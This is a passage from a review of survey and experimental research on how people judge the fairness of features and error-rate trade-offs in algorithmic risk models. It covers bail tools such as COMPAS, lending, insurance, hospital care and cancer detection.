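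Most of that loss seems to come from leaving out age. In the 2018 analysis, accuracy rose sharply once the model used age and then levelled off, so gender and race can't have added much. Leaving out gender can still harm women. Because most defendants are men, a model can overestimate the risk of nearly every woman, as the federal PCRA did, without losing much overall accuracy.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that models with high process fairness had similar error rates for white and non-white people. They explain that the features people accepted happened to carry little information about race, and warn that this may not hold in other data. Part of the result is trivial, since a model with no features uses nothing people could object to and treats everyone alike. In the 2016 analysis, even the most accurate model, which used race, had error rates that the researchers considered fairly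 even between the two groups.

*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that there are few methods for making a model's process fair. It lists selecting features by human judgement and a newer approach that uses explanations of a model's decisions to assess how the model treats different groups.

### Ten facts from the COMPAS questionnaire

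The votes show what people accept but not why. To find out, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 576 Americans, 196 of them Mechanical Turk workers and 380 from a panel that roughly matched the US population. Participants read that judges in Broward County had started using a computer program to help decide who gets bail, and that the program used a particular kind of information. They then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that using this information was fair. The table gives the Mechanical Turk workers' answers, leaving out the neutral ones.

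| Feature | Fair (5 to 7) | Unfair (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 95% | 3% |
| Own criminal history | 94% | 3% |
| Substance abuse | 68% | 24% |
| Stability of employment and living situation | 62% | 29% |
| Personality | 46% | 44% |
| Criminal attitudes | 40% | 51% |
| Neighbourhood safety | 30% | 64% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 26% | 67% |
| Quality of social life and free time | 23% | 70% |
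| Education and school behaviour | 21% | 71% |

All ten features come from the questionnaire of a tool that courts were already using, and most of these participants objected to five of them. They were almost evenly split on personality, for which the example question was whether the defendant can "sweet talk" people. The panel ranked the features in a similar order, but its members were more inclined to call them fair and agreed with one another less.

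### The eight properties

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues drew eight properties from law, philosophy and the social sciences, and proposed that people judge a feature by them. In the main survey, participants rated every feature on fairness and on all eight properties. The last column shows how much each extra point on a property multiplied the odds that a person would call the feature fair. A number above 1 means the property made people more accepting of the feature.

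| Property | Example from COMPAS | Effect on odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: can anyone assess it reliably? | Asking whether a hungry person has a right to steal may not reveal what the defendant believes | 1.27 |
| Relevance: does it matter to this decision? | School grades may have no bearing on bail | 2.47 |
| Privacy: is it private? | Whether the defendant used heroin or cocaine as a juvenile | 0.95 |
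| Volitionality: can the person change it by choice? | Nobody chooses whether their parents are arrested | 1.18 |
| Causes the outcome: can it lead the person to breach bail? | The current charge might | 1.29 |
| Causes a vicious cycle: can using it make things worse? | Jailing people because their friends have records gives their other friends one more friend with a record | 0.84 |
| Causes disparity: does using it hurt a legally protected group? | Asking about crime in the neighbourhood might | 0.95 (could be chance) |
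| Caused by group membership: does it result from belonging to such a group? | Having friends who have been arrested might | 1.03 (could be chance) |

Relevance mattered far more than any other property. If a person was equally likely to call a feature fair or unfair, one more point of relevance raised the chance that they called it fair from 50% to 71%. In a pilot survey that asked people for their reasons, 74% of answers mentioned relevance, and fewer than 3% gave a reason outside the list. Michele Albach and James Wright have since tested the properties in six fields, including loans and insurance.

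To test how well the eight properties explain people's judgments, the researchers trained a simple model on half of the answers and used it to predict the rest. Using only the property ratings, the model correctly predicted whether someone would call a feature fair in 88% of cases for Mechanical Turk workers and 87% for the panel. If neutral answers count as fair, always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers. Most of the model's mistakes involved people without a firm view. It was wrong about a third of the time when someone gave a neutral or slightly unfair rating, and 1% of the time when someone called a feature completely fair.

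This is impressive, but the property ratings and the fairness ratings may not be as separate as the model requires. "Relevant for making this decision" is close in meaning to "fair to use in this decision", and a person who dislikes a feature may call it irrelevant for that reason. In another pilot, the researchers left out the fairness question, and the spread of property ratings hardly changed. That rules out a large shift across the whole group, but it doesn't show that each person judged relevance before fairness.

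### Disagreement about facts

People can disagree about whether a feature is fair because they see the facts differently or because they weigh the same facts differently. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found mostly the first kind of disagreement. A single formula, which predicts a person's fairness judgments from how they rate each feature's properties, was at least 80% accurate for more than 85% of the Mechanical Turk workers. Its predictions were about as divided as the workers' real judgments. Because the formula weighs the properties the same way for everyone, the divisions in its predictions can only come from differences in how people rated the properties.

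People disagreed most about causes. The researchers scored agreement from 0, when answers are spread evenly over the scale, to 1, when everyone gives the same answer. Agreement exceeded 0.5 for at least some features on relevance, reliability and privacy. It was below 0.5 for every feature on volitionality and the four properties about causes, and below 0.2 on the two about discrimination. So participants had almost no shared view of whether, for example, asking about neighbourhood crime hurts a protected group.

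The researchers find this hopeful because better data might settle some factual disagreements, such as whether having friends with criminal records makes people more likely to breach bail. But several of the properties are only partly factual. Whether a person can "choose" to stop using drugs, or whether school grades are "relevant" to bail, depends on moral views about responsibility and the purpose of bail. Some of the disagreement that the study attributes to facts is probably moral too.

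### Applying the properties to race and gender

Neither race nor gender was among the ten features, so the study cannot by itself explain why people object to using them. It can only suggest what someone who reasons this way would say about them.

Reliability and privacy count mildly in favour of using a defendant's gender and race. A court can usually record both fairly easily, and most people probably consider them less private than past drug use. Volitionality counts against using them, because defendants don't control either. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that the least acceptable features in their survey were also the ones beyond a defendant's control.

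But lack of choice can't explain why people mind the use of age less than gender, and gender less than race, since nobody chooses any of the three. In *Evidence-based sentencing*, Scurich and Monahan (2016) asked over 600 people, weighted to represent the US population, about giving shorter sentences to older offenders than to younger ones, to women than to men, and to white offenders than to Black ones, all else being equal. More than three-quarters were open to using age and almost half to using gender, while more than three-quarters were against using race. The 2016 bail survey found the same order. Another exception is that people in the New York survey accepted "fitting a relevant description", even though it concerns a person's body.

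Relevance and cause explain this better. A man of 60 might commit fewer crimes than a man of 20 because of his age, and many people would say something similar about women and men. Few would say that race itself makes anyone commit crimes. If race predicts arrests, it does so because it is linked to other things, such as poverty or heavier policing. If the estimate for relevance carried over to race, and someone rated race three points less relevant than age, the odds of their calling race fair to use would be about 15 times lower than for age. The researchers don't expect their estimates to hold exactly in other settings.

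The vicious-cycle property counts against using race if higher scores put more Black people in jail and so make it harder for them to keep jobs and homes. Disparity could count for or against using either attribute, since doing so can raise or lower a disadvantaged group's scores. The last property hardly applies, because race is not a result of belonging to a racial group.

Neither of the two properties about discrimination had a detectable effect on judgments in 2018, so the formula would imply that people object to race mainly because they think it is irrelevant. That is hard to believe, given the results of the 2016 survey. When participants were asked to suppose that a feature raised Black people's ratings, fewer of them accepted it, for all nine features. The share who accepted the degree of the current charge fell by 16 percentage points. Disparity evidently matters to people when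 they are told about it. In 2018 they had to guess whether a feature caused any, and their guesses differed so much that they may not have helped to predict judgments.

People's guesses about race may also be more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. Palo Alto University's *Bail reform* summarises a survey of 420 Californians, of whom only 16% expected a bail algorithm to reduce racial and economic disparities. Nearly all the others split evenly between expecting no effect and expecting the disparities to get worse. People with these expectations may well assume that a model that uses race will hurt Black defendants if they are told nothing else about it.

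The list of properties also leaves out the objection that sorting defendants by race is wrong in itself. Hardly anyone in the pilot survey gave a reason outside the list, but the pilot did not ask about race or gender. In *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022) later asked 329 Americans about both, using the 2018 wording, mainly to study the influence of politics and experience. Participants rated the use of race, gender and age unfair, but the researchers did not ask them to rate the eight properties.

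### Voting with the data in view

*Crowdsourcing Perceptions of Fair Predictors for Machine Learning* (van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2019) provides some direct evidence on people's reasons. In the study, 90 Mechanical Turk workers joined online chat rooms, alone or in groups of three, where a bot showed them graphs of how reoffending in Broward County varied with each of 11 features. For each feature, participants voted on whether it was likely to introduce unwanted bias and should be removed. Groups then discussed it and voted again if they had disagreed.

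Keeping prior charges in the model got 93% of the vote, and keeping age got 87%. Voters also chose to keep the defendant's sex. Both sets of groups voted to remove race, but the people who voted alone did not.

The participants' comments fit the explanation that people judge a feature by whether it is relevant to reoffending and whether it causes it. One participant agreed to drop race but voted to keep sex because men and women probably offend at very different rates, in their view. Another changed two group members' minds by arguing that race doesn't "inherently" make someone more likely to reoffend. A third kept race reluctantly: "I really hate to include this one, but the chart doesn't lie."

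For two of the 11 features, height and handedness, the researchers invented graphs in which taller people and left-handed people reoffended more, to check that participants were paying attention. Most participants voted to remove both features, and only 13% wanted to keep handedness. The graph made handedness look useful, and the public doesn't usually worry about how courts treat left-handed people. Participants may have realized the graphs were fake. If they didn't, the most likely explanation is that they also wanted a believable reason for the pattern in the data.

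A much larger share of people accepted the use of age here than in the 2016 survey, where 44% called it fair. The questions were different, and a person can think a feature is somewhat unfair without wanting it removed. The graphs probably also made people more willing to accept age, but the one for race could mislead. Each graph showed one feature on its own, so this one compared all Black defendants with all white defendants, not just those with the same age and record.

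In a later experiment with 80 people, van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) found that the choice of visualisation also significantly changed how fair participants thought a feature was (*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*).

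## Whether greater accuracy makes a feature seem fair: bail, loans, insurance and other fields

People who call a feature relevant to a bail decision usually also call it fair. But by "relevant" they may mean that the feature makes predictions more accurate, or just that using it is fair. In *The Role of Accuracy in Algorithmic Process Fairness Across Multiple Domains*, Albach and Wright (2021) tried to separate the two meanings and to find out whether people reason the same way outside the courts. Albach (2021), a master's thesis with the same title, describes the surveys in full. The surveys involved 2,157 Mechanical Turk workers, including pilot participants.

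### Six kinds of decision

Each participant in the main surveys read about one of six decisions, chosen at random, and rated from 1 to 7 how fair it would be to use each of eight to ten features. The surveys covered 56 features in all, many from systems already in use.

| Decision | Source of the features | Examples | Agreement about gender or race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | COMPAS | Criminal history, education | Not tested |
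| Investigating a report to child protection | Screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Parents' welfare history, child's juvenile justice history | Not tested separately |
| Extra care to keep patients from returning to hospital | PARR, a model that predicts readmission | Age, major health conditions | Gender 0.11, race 0.23 |
| Insurance rates | Online quote forms | Credit history, marital status | Gender 0.36 |
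| Loans | Information that banks may use | Income, credit history | Gender 0.57 |
| Unemployment aid | A Polish government program | Work history, disability | Gender 0.38 |

The last column shows how much participants agreed with one another about fairness, because Albach gives agreement scores instead of average ratings. As in the 2018 bail study, answers are grouped into fair, neutral and unfair, and scores run from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). For comparison, criminal history scored 0.75 in the bail survey.

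A score of 0.57 for gender in loans means that 82% to 87% of people gave the same answer, almost certainly "unfair". People were much more divided about gender in hospital care, where no more than about 57% gave the same answer. One likely reason is that patients who get a high score from the model receive extra help, whereas loan applicants who get a high-risk score are refused.

In a pilot with 50 people, answers did not differ detectably between questions that mentioned a machine-learning program and questions that described a decision made by humans. A pilot that small could reliably detect only a large difference.

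### Predicting judgments in one field from another

Participants also rated how well each of the eight properties from the 2018 bail study applied to each feature. Albach used these ratings to predict whether a person would call a feature fair. The first step was to drop neutral answers and sort the rest into "fair" and "unfair". A method called logistic regression then gave each property a weight:

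log-odds of "fair" = w₀ + w₁ × relevance + w₂ × reliability + … + w₈ × privacy

If the sum is above zero, the formula predicts "fair". A computer set the weights using a random half of the answers, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times with different halves. On average, the predictions were right 82.6% of the time for bail. The lowest average was 77.7%, for unemployment aid, and the highest was 87.6%, for loans.

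The researchers then used the weights from one field to predict opinions in another, for example predicting opinions about bail with a formula based only on loans. These predictions were right about 80% of the time. On average, they were at most 2.2 percentage points less accurate than predictions from the field's own formula.

Albach concludes that people reason about fairness in similar ways across the six fields, so findings about bail may apply elsewhere. People disagree about what properties a feature has, but they seem to give those properties similar weight. However, the result would look much the same if people simply took "relevant" to mean "fair" in every field, because a formula that relied on relevance would then work in all of them.

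### Replacing relevance with accuracy

In most fields, relevance alone predicted fairness judgments better than the other seven properties combined, and often as well as all eight together. Many of the other properties, used alone, were barely more accurate than always guessing the more common answer.

This is odd, because people say they have many reasons for their ratings. When 425 people in another pilot chose explanations for their own ratings, at least 30% in each field picked each of the eight properties. Albach suggests that people may choose the other properties mainly alongside relevance. For example, if someone calls a feature both irrelevant and private, the first reason is enough to predict their rating.

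After the original survey of 485 people, Albach ran two more to find out what people meant by "relevant". One, with 585 people, replaced the statement about relevance with a statement that using the feature "would increase the accuracy" of decisions. The other, with 592 people, left out the relevance statement.

When accuracy replaced relevance, the full formula predicted judgments less well in every field except hospital care, so some people had probably used "relevant" to mean "fair". But accuracy alone still usually predicted judgments better than the other seven properties together. Relevance had not simply been hiding the influence of those seven, because they predicted hardly any better in the survey without it, though reliability and causing the outcome gained weight in most fields.

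The three surveys recruited people at different times and under different rules, which weakens the comparison. The first accepted only "master" workers, whom Amazon selects for their record of approved work, while the later ones were open to more people. A small check found no significant difference between the two kinds of worker. Still, some of the drop in predictive power could come from less careful answers rather than the change of wording.

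### Exceptions in hospitals and insurance

About 68% of participants were white and 59% were men, so Albach repeated the analysis without white participants and then without men. In four of the six fields the conclusions about accuracy stayed the same.

Hospital care was an exception when white participants were left out, because neither relevance nor accuracy then had a detectable effect in the full formula. In the original survey, relevance was still the best single predictor of the eight properties, but in the accuracy survey the best was whether people thought the feature could cause a patient to be readmitted. When men were left out of the insurance results, accuracy no longer predicted judgments as well as relevance had.

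These exceptions are weak evidence. If participants were spread evenly, the accuracy survey had only about 30 people who weren't white in the hospital group and about 40 women in the insurance group. An effect can become statistically undetectable just because the sample is smaller, and an analysis that covers six fields, several surveys and two ways of dividing the sample will produce some odd results by chance. Albach calls for more research on both.

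Participants' own characteristics had few direct effects on their fairness ratings. Only 5 of 504 possible effects passed a strict statistical test. In one, people with more education were more likely to accept gender as a feature in loan decisions. In the other four, Black participants were more likely to accept features such as income in loan decisions and current charges in bail decisions.

### When everyone hears that the data predict

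Albach's participants had to guess whether a feature improved accuracy, but Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, told people that it did. YouGov, a survey company, presented two scenarios to 1,095 Americans, with answers weighted to represent the adult population. In one, a car insurer wanted to predict who would file a claim so that it could charge them more or refuse to insure them. In the other, a lender wanted to predict who would fail to repay on time. Both companies had "done statistical analysis" and said that each type of information helped to predict the outcome.

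Participants rated 16 types of data in each scenario, from 1 (very unfair) to 5 (very fair). The table gives some of the averages.

| Data | Car insurance | Lending |
|---|---|---|
| Accident history | 4.07 | Not asked |
| Paying rent on time | Not asked | 3.97 |
| Speeding tickets | 3.98 | 2.75 |
| Credit score | 2.76 | 3.82 |
| Income | 2.37 | 3.58 |
| Number of past addresses | 2.45 | 2.89 |
| Postcode | 2.58 | 2.37 |
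| Gender | 2.03 | 1.94 |
| Race or ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.86 |
| Websites visited | 1.74 | 1.92 |
| Grocery purchases | 1.70 | 1.97 |

A statistical link was often not enough to make a feature seem fair. Three-quarters of people thought it fair for an insurer to use speeding tickets, but only a third thought it fair for a lender, even though both companies said the tickets were predictive. Gender's average fairness rating was about 2 ("somewhat unfair"), even for car insurance, where many states allow companies to use it. Race was rated about as unfair as grocery purchases.

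Kiviat asked participants to explain some of their ratings. Those who called a feature fair sometimes mentioned statistics, but far more often they explained why it made sense for the feature to be linked to the outcome. Some reasoned, for example, that people who pay their television bill on time will probably repay a loan on time too. Others treated the data as a sign of character and argued that someone responsible with credit would also be a responsible driver.

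People who called a feature unfair sometimes denied that it predicted anything. More often they objected that it grouped people who had behaved well with people who had behaved badly. Someone may move house, for example, because of an eviction or because of a better job. One participant wrote about insurers tracking what time people drive: "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." About 30% thought it fair for an insurer to use driving times, compared with 50% for data on hard braking and sharp turns. Both kinds of data come from the same device in the car, so a general dislike of being tracked can't explain the difference.

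One participant objected to lenders counting past addresses, even while granting that it might "statistically work for the lender". They thought it could be "grossly unfair" to someone like them, who had moved often and always repaid. Kiviat thinks people accept many group averages but object when a group includes people who, in their view, don't belong together.

These explanations concern addresses, credit scores, driving data and unpaid bills. Nobody had to explain a rating for race or gender, so people may have objected to the use of race and groceries for quite different reasons, even though the scores were similar. The scenarios also didn't specify who would pay more, which would matter a great deal to someone who judges fairness by outcomes.

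Policymakers have reacted similarly. *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), an earlier study by Kiviat, examines their resistance to insurers' use of credit scores, which predict claims. The policymakers wanted an acceptable explanation of why credit scores and claims were linked, and they worried about people whose bad credit was not their fault. The industry answered that a good credit score was a sign of personal responsibility. If that kind of argument works on the public too, a company could make a feature seem fairer without improving its predictions.

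### Does believing in accuracy cause approval?

Albach's surveys show that people who think a feature improves accuracy tend to call it fair. Their belief about accuracy may lead them to approve of the feature. The influence may also run the other way, since someone who dislikes the use of a feature may be quick to doubt that it works, while someone who accepts it has little reason to question it. Or both answers may come from a third belief, for example that reckless people get into debt and also crash their cars. Albach randomly varied whether the fairness questions came first, but the order of the questions can't show which opinion a person formed first.

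A newer survey gives some reason to suspect that approval comes first, at least in part. In *Discrimination and AI in Insurance*, Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues (2025) asked 999 Dutch adults about insurance pricing. Respondents rated most of the practices unfair, including setting car insurance premiums by gender, postcode or house number. They rated setting premiums by how a person drives, as measured by a tracker in the car, as slightly fair.

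Participants also said whether they found each practice "logical", and these answers accounted for 84% of the variation in perceived fairness, compared with 54% for whether customers could influence their premium. The regression appears to use one average per person, so it mainly compares people who approve of insurers' methods in general with people who don't. Someone who tends to tick "agree" would also score high on both logic and fairness.

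Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues asked people about charging more for burglary insurance in neighbourhoods with more burglaries, which meant that poorer people paid more on average. People rated this about 1.8 out of 5 for fairness and, on average, called it illogical. Most people presumably see a connection between burglaries in an area and burglary claims, so many probably said "illogical" because they disapproved. Disapproval could also affect answers to a question about accuracy, although "increases the accuracy" is a more specific phrase and leaves less room for this.

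The best evidence that greater accuracy makes a feature seem fairer is still the 2016 bail survey, in which about twice as many people accepted race and gender when asked to assume that these improved accuracy. In Kiviat's survey, participants rated gender "somewhat unfair" even though all of them had been told it was predictive. The public may trust a court with the information more than a company that makes money from it. Kiviat's participants may also have doubted the companies' claim, whereas the bail survey asked people to assume the improvement. The statement about prediction may still have raised every score in Kiviat's survey, since nobody rated the same data without it.

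The direction of causation matters because Albach suggests that accuracy could itself measure how fair a process seems, and that removing unpopular features could make a model seem less fair by making it less accurate. That would follow only if beliefs about accuracy cause approval and are roughly correct. Otherwise, adding gender to gain a percentage point of accuracy might just make people dislike the model more.

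### What a randomised test would need to vary

A randomised test could assign each participant to one of three groups. The first would read that adding a feature, such as gender in a bail model, raises the share of correct predictions by five percentage points. The second would read that adding it makes no difference to accuracy, and the third would read nothing about accuracy. Participants should answer the fairness question first and then say how accurate they think the model is, to check whether they believed what they read. Detecting a rise from 26% to 36% in the share who accept the use of gender would take about 330 people per group, by the usual statistical standards.

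The versions would otherwise have to be alike. Some readers may take "more accurate" to mean that fewer dangerous people go free, while others may think fewer harmless people go to jail. Accuracy can also differ between groups of defendants. Every version should therefore give the same numbers of men and women detained. Kiviat's results are a reason to vary the explanation separately, by giving half the participants in each group a plausible explanation of why gender predicts reoffending. If accuracy matters in itself, it should increase approval even among people who don't get the explanation.

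To test the reverse effect, researchers could change how much people approve of using a feature and see whether their beliefs about its accuracy change too. For example, they could tell a random half of participants that defendants had agreed to the use of their school grades. Consent has no obvious bearing on how well grades predict reoffending, so if this half rated grades as more predictive than the other half did, that would be good evidence that approval affects beliefs about accuracy.

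## Ignoring race or equalising error rates: experiments on bail and cancer detection

People who accept a feature because it makes a model more accurate may not have considered whom the model's remaining mistakes affect. A model can be about equally accurate for Black and white defendants and still wrongly flag Black defendants far more often. COMPAS did this, and after the debate that followed, researchers had several competing measures of fairness to ask the public about.

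### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica based its charge of racial bias on the tool's false positive rates, which were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe answered that the tool was equally accurate for both groups, and the Broward County counts supported this. Among defendants with a medium or high score, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had a new arrest, so such a score meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for either group.

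The share of flagged people who go on to have the predicted outcome is a model's precision. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the gaps ProPublica cited follow directly from using a tool without predictive bias on groups that reoffend at different rates. The reason lies in how the quantities fit together:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

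The false negative rate is the share of actual reoffenders the model fails to flag. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the group with the higher base rate has the higher false positive rate.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 500 reoffend in the first group and 400 in the second. In both groups the model flags 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend (its precision). In the first group it correctly flags 300 people and wrongly flags 200, which is 40% of those who do not reoffend. In the second it correctly flags 240 and wrongly flags 160, or 27%. A developer could raise the second group's false positive rate to 40% and keep precision at 60%, but the model would then have to flag 360 of that group's 400 reoffenders, so the false negative rates would no longer match. The later version of the paper, *Fair prediction with disparate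 impact* (2017), proves that when base rates differ, a tool with equal precision across groups must have unequal false positive rates or unequal false negative rates, unless it makes no mistakes.

A model can have equal overall accuracy and equal error rates across groups without having equal precision. If it misjudged 30% of reoffenders and 30% of everyone else, it would be 70% accurate for both groups, whatever their base rates, but its precision would be 70% in the first group of the example and 61% in the second. Harrison and colleagues describe the COMPAS dispute as a necessary choice between equal accuracy and equal false positive rates. That is true of precision but not of overall accuracy, which is the measure they used in their experiment.

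### Two imperfect models for bail

Harrison and colleagues told their 502 participants about a fictional city that wanted a model to decide which people charged with non-violent offences get bail. The model predicted whether a defendant would turn up for trial. Each participant compared two models, shown as bar graphs. Each model equalised one property that the other left unequal.

| Property | Unequal version | Equal version |
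|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% and 53% | 61% |
| Share granted bail | 65% and 41% | 53% |
| Share mistakenly denied bail (false positive rate) | 45% and 24% | 35% |
| Use of race | Model uses race | Model does not use race |

The researchers took some of these rates from the COMPAS data and invented the rest. The four properties make six pairs. For each pair, the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants in one version and Black defendants in the other. That made twelve conditions, with about 42 people in each.

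Participants showed a clear preference in both versions only when choosing between equal false positive rates and equal accuracy. When the unequal rates disadvantaged white defendants, 53.7% of participants preferred the model with equal false positive rates and 14.6% the one with equal accuracy. When they disadvantaged Black defendants, the shares were 56.8% and 18.2%. The rest were unsure. Participants also preferred equal false positive rates to equal bail rates, by 47.4% to 15.8%, but only in the version that disadvantaged white defendants.

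The choice of numbers may partly explain the main result. The model with equal false positive rates had accuracies of 79% and 53%, an average of 66%, while the model with equal accuracy was only 61% accurate. The false positive rates averaged about 35% for both models. Someone who wanted the more accurate model would therefore have picked the one with equal false positive rates. The wording may have mattered too, because "mistakenly denied bail" describes a harm to a person, while "accuracy" combines that mistake with releasing someone who then misses trial.

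Equal error rates did not always make a model seem fair. One participant called a model unbiased because it mistakenly denied bail to 35% of each group, but only "somewhat fair" because they thought 35% was a lot. 39% of participants rated at least one model as both hardly biased and hardly fair.

### Blind models with unequal results

Three of the six pairs set ignoring race against another property. In each, the model that ignored race had unequal rates and the model that used race had equal ones, so participants had to decide whether equal rates justified using race. None of the six versions of this choice produced a statistically significant preference, and in every version at least 24.4% of participants took each side.

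Nyarko and colleagues, who went on to ask about blind models directly, later described these results as a general preference for blind models. The figures neither establish such a preference nor rule it out. In the pairs that involved accuracy, participants did not clearly prefer the blind model, even though it had the higher average accuracy. But the groups were so small that the split of 47.4% to 15.8% over bail rates only just passed the statistical test, so the experiment could easily have missed a milder preference. Harrison and colleagues tested each of the six conditions separately, and a single test across all of them, with about 250 people, would have had a better chance of finding it.

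Participants also rated each model's fairness separately. These ratings offer more support for blindness, but they varied with which race the model favoured. Participants clearly leaned towards "fair" for only one of the 24 models, which did not use race and granted bail to 65% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants. Of the people who saw it, 80.6% called it mostly or completely fair. When the same blind model favoured white defendants by the same margin, only 51.2% did.

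People who object only to the use of race in the decision process should rate those two models alike. The drop suggests that many people also cared who got bail. A gap that wide between groups of about 40 would be significant on a standard test by itself, but it was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Only ten of the 502 participants cited which group was disadvantaged as a reason for choosing one model over the other. Others may not have noticed its influence or may not have wanted to mention it.

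Few participants suspected that other features were acting as proxies for race. When a model ignored race but treated the groups differently, participants suggested in only 6.2% of their written answers that race or another sensitive attribute must have played a part. One wrote: "It states that race is not a factor, but clearly it is." Most seem to have assumed that a model without race as an input was unaffected by race. Some of the support for blind models may therefore come from a belief that they keep race out of the decision, which can be false if the model uses proxies.

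People who accepted the use of race often justified it by equality between the groups. One said of a model that used race and was equally accurate for both groups, "I think that makes the use of the data justified." Most of those who rated such a model "not at all fair" objected to its use of race despite the equal accuracy.

### Models against human judges

Many participants preferred a human judge to whichever of the two models they chose. This preference was statistically significant in eight of the twelve conditions, where between 58.3% and 80.5% favoured the judge. Participants did not significantly prefer a model in any condition. Even in the condition where 80.6% considered the blind model fair, only 44.4% would have used a model instead of a judge.

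In about three-quarters of the explanations for preferring a judge, participants mentioned a judge's ability to decide case by case. Some participants also expected judges to be less biased. One wrote that a judge "would be able to take race out of the equation", although the blind models in the study also nominally ignored race. Others thought that people are biased and models are not.

The comparison was uneven, because participants saw the models' mistakes but had to imagine the judge's. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy Than Identical Human Assessments*, removed that difference by showing people assessments of loan applicants and saying that either a statistical model or a human analyst had made them. People rated the same assessments less fair when they thought a model had made them. They rated a human who was biased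 against women about the same as an unbiased algorithm. So people may prefer judges without thinking that judges make fewer mistakes.

### Cancer detection for "Race A" and "Race B"

The bail participants saw how two models performed, but not how well any model could perform for each group. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) added that information. They asked 85 people about a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of two races, called Race A and Race B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate, a model trained only on Race B is 78% accurate, and the hospital has three times as much data for Race A. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

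- 88% accuracy for both races
- 83% accuracy for both races
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

The accuracy of the separate models varied in seven ways and the amount of data in four, and every participant rated all 28 combinations. Some questions left out the accuracies, the data quantities or both. The options always included two equal systems, one more accurate than the other, and one unequal system.

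| Accuracy of the separate models | Ratings of the three systems |
|---|---|
| Not stated | Equal at the higher accuracy rated fairest |
| Same for both races | Both equal systems rated fairer than the unequal one |
| Ten points apart | Unequal system rated fairest on average |

In the last case, the lead over the system with average accuracy was statistically significant. The lead over the system with high accuracy for everyone was weaker. In three of four comparisons it was significant only by a looser standard than researchers normally use, and in the fourth it was not significant even by that standard.

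It is odd that people rated 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B as fairer than 88% for both, since the unequal system is worse for Race B and no better for Race A. The most likely reason is that participants took the separate models as evidence of how hard the cancer is to detect in each race. If the best available model for Race B reaches 78%, a final system that also reaches 78% has not lowered performance for those patients. Participants would then see the gap as a property of the disease and think it fair for the system to leave it in place.

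The answers about data fit this explanation. When the race with lower accuracy had more data, a shortage of data couldn't explain the gap, and participants rated the unequal system significantly higher in three of four comparisons. When the race with lower accuracy had less data, the unequal system still had the highest average rating, but the differences could be due to chance. Some participants presumably thought the hospital should collect more data before accepting the gap.

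Other explanations are less flattering. The MIT researchers suggest anchoring, in which people judge a number by comparing it with one they have just seen. The unequal system had the same two accuracies as the question, so it was the obvious match. Technically trained participants may also have doubted that a joint model could reach 88% accuracy for Race B when a dedicated one had reached only 78%.

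The researchers chose to show accuracies because base rates are confusing here. If only 2% of a group has cancer, a useless model that always predicts "no cancer" is 98% accurate. But a gap in accuracy doesn't show which group has more cancer, or whether the system misses cases or raises false alarms, so participants judged the gap without knowing what the mistakes were.

They were also an unusual group, recruited through computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data science. Participants were between 21 and 42 years old, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the midpoint of the scale. People with this background know that more data usually improves a model, and much of the public may not. The researchers excluded another 295 people who started the survey but left questions unanswered or failed quality checks. One check removed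 people who gave nearly the same rating throughout, which excludes careless respondents but also anyone who thought the systems were about equally fair.

The names "Race A" and "Race B" kept participants from drawing on their beliefs about particular groups, but also removed the history that makes racial gaps in medicine troubling. People who learn that a system works worse for Black patients may think of unequal access to care, or of research that left Black patients out, and may be less willing to blame the disease. In the bail experiment, a blind model seemed to lose support when it favoured white defendants rather than Black ones. The cancer experiment could not produce a similar effect because participants did not know which group was which. The questions also did not say whether the final system received race as an input, so the answers concern unequal performance, not the use of race.

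### Predictions for ten people at a time

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred participants' preferred measure of fairness from a series of choices instead of asking them to pick one. Each question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, gender and true outcome, and two algorithms' predictions for each person. Participants said which algorithm was more discriminatory. One hundred people answered up to 20 such questions about crime, and another hundred about skin cancer.

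A computer compared each person's answers with four definitions of fairness. These were equal outcomes, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, and equal shares of mistakes among the people flagged. It gave each definition a starting probability of 25% and updated it after every answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of that answer from someone who holds the definition

Suppose someone who wants equal outcomes has a 60% chance of giving a particular answer, and someone who wants equal false negative rates has a 40% chance. That answer multiplies the odds in favour of equal outcomes by 1.5, and ten such answers multiply them by about 58. The computer picked each new question to separate the remaining definitions as sharply as possible. In simulations, random questions needed at least 600 answers to do what the computer's questions did in about 20.

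Equal outcomes was the definition of fairness that matched the most participants, 80% on crime and 73% on skin cancer, with more than 80% certainty in each case. No other definition matched more than 4%, and the remaining participants fitted none of them. The researchers had expected most people to favour equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

Srivastava and colleagues also asked people to choose between three algorithms for skin cancer. The first was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men, the second 90% and 92%, and the third 86% for both. More people chose the first, which was the most accurate overall, for skin cancer than for flu, where mistakes matter less. The researchers concluded that people put accuracy above equality when the stakes are high. But the first algorithm was more accurate than the third for both women and men, so choosing it may only show that people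 don't want equality that makes everybody worse off.

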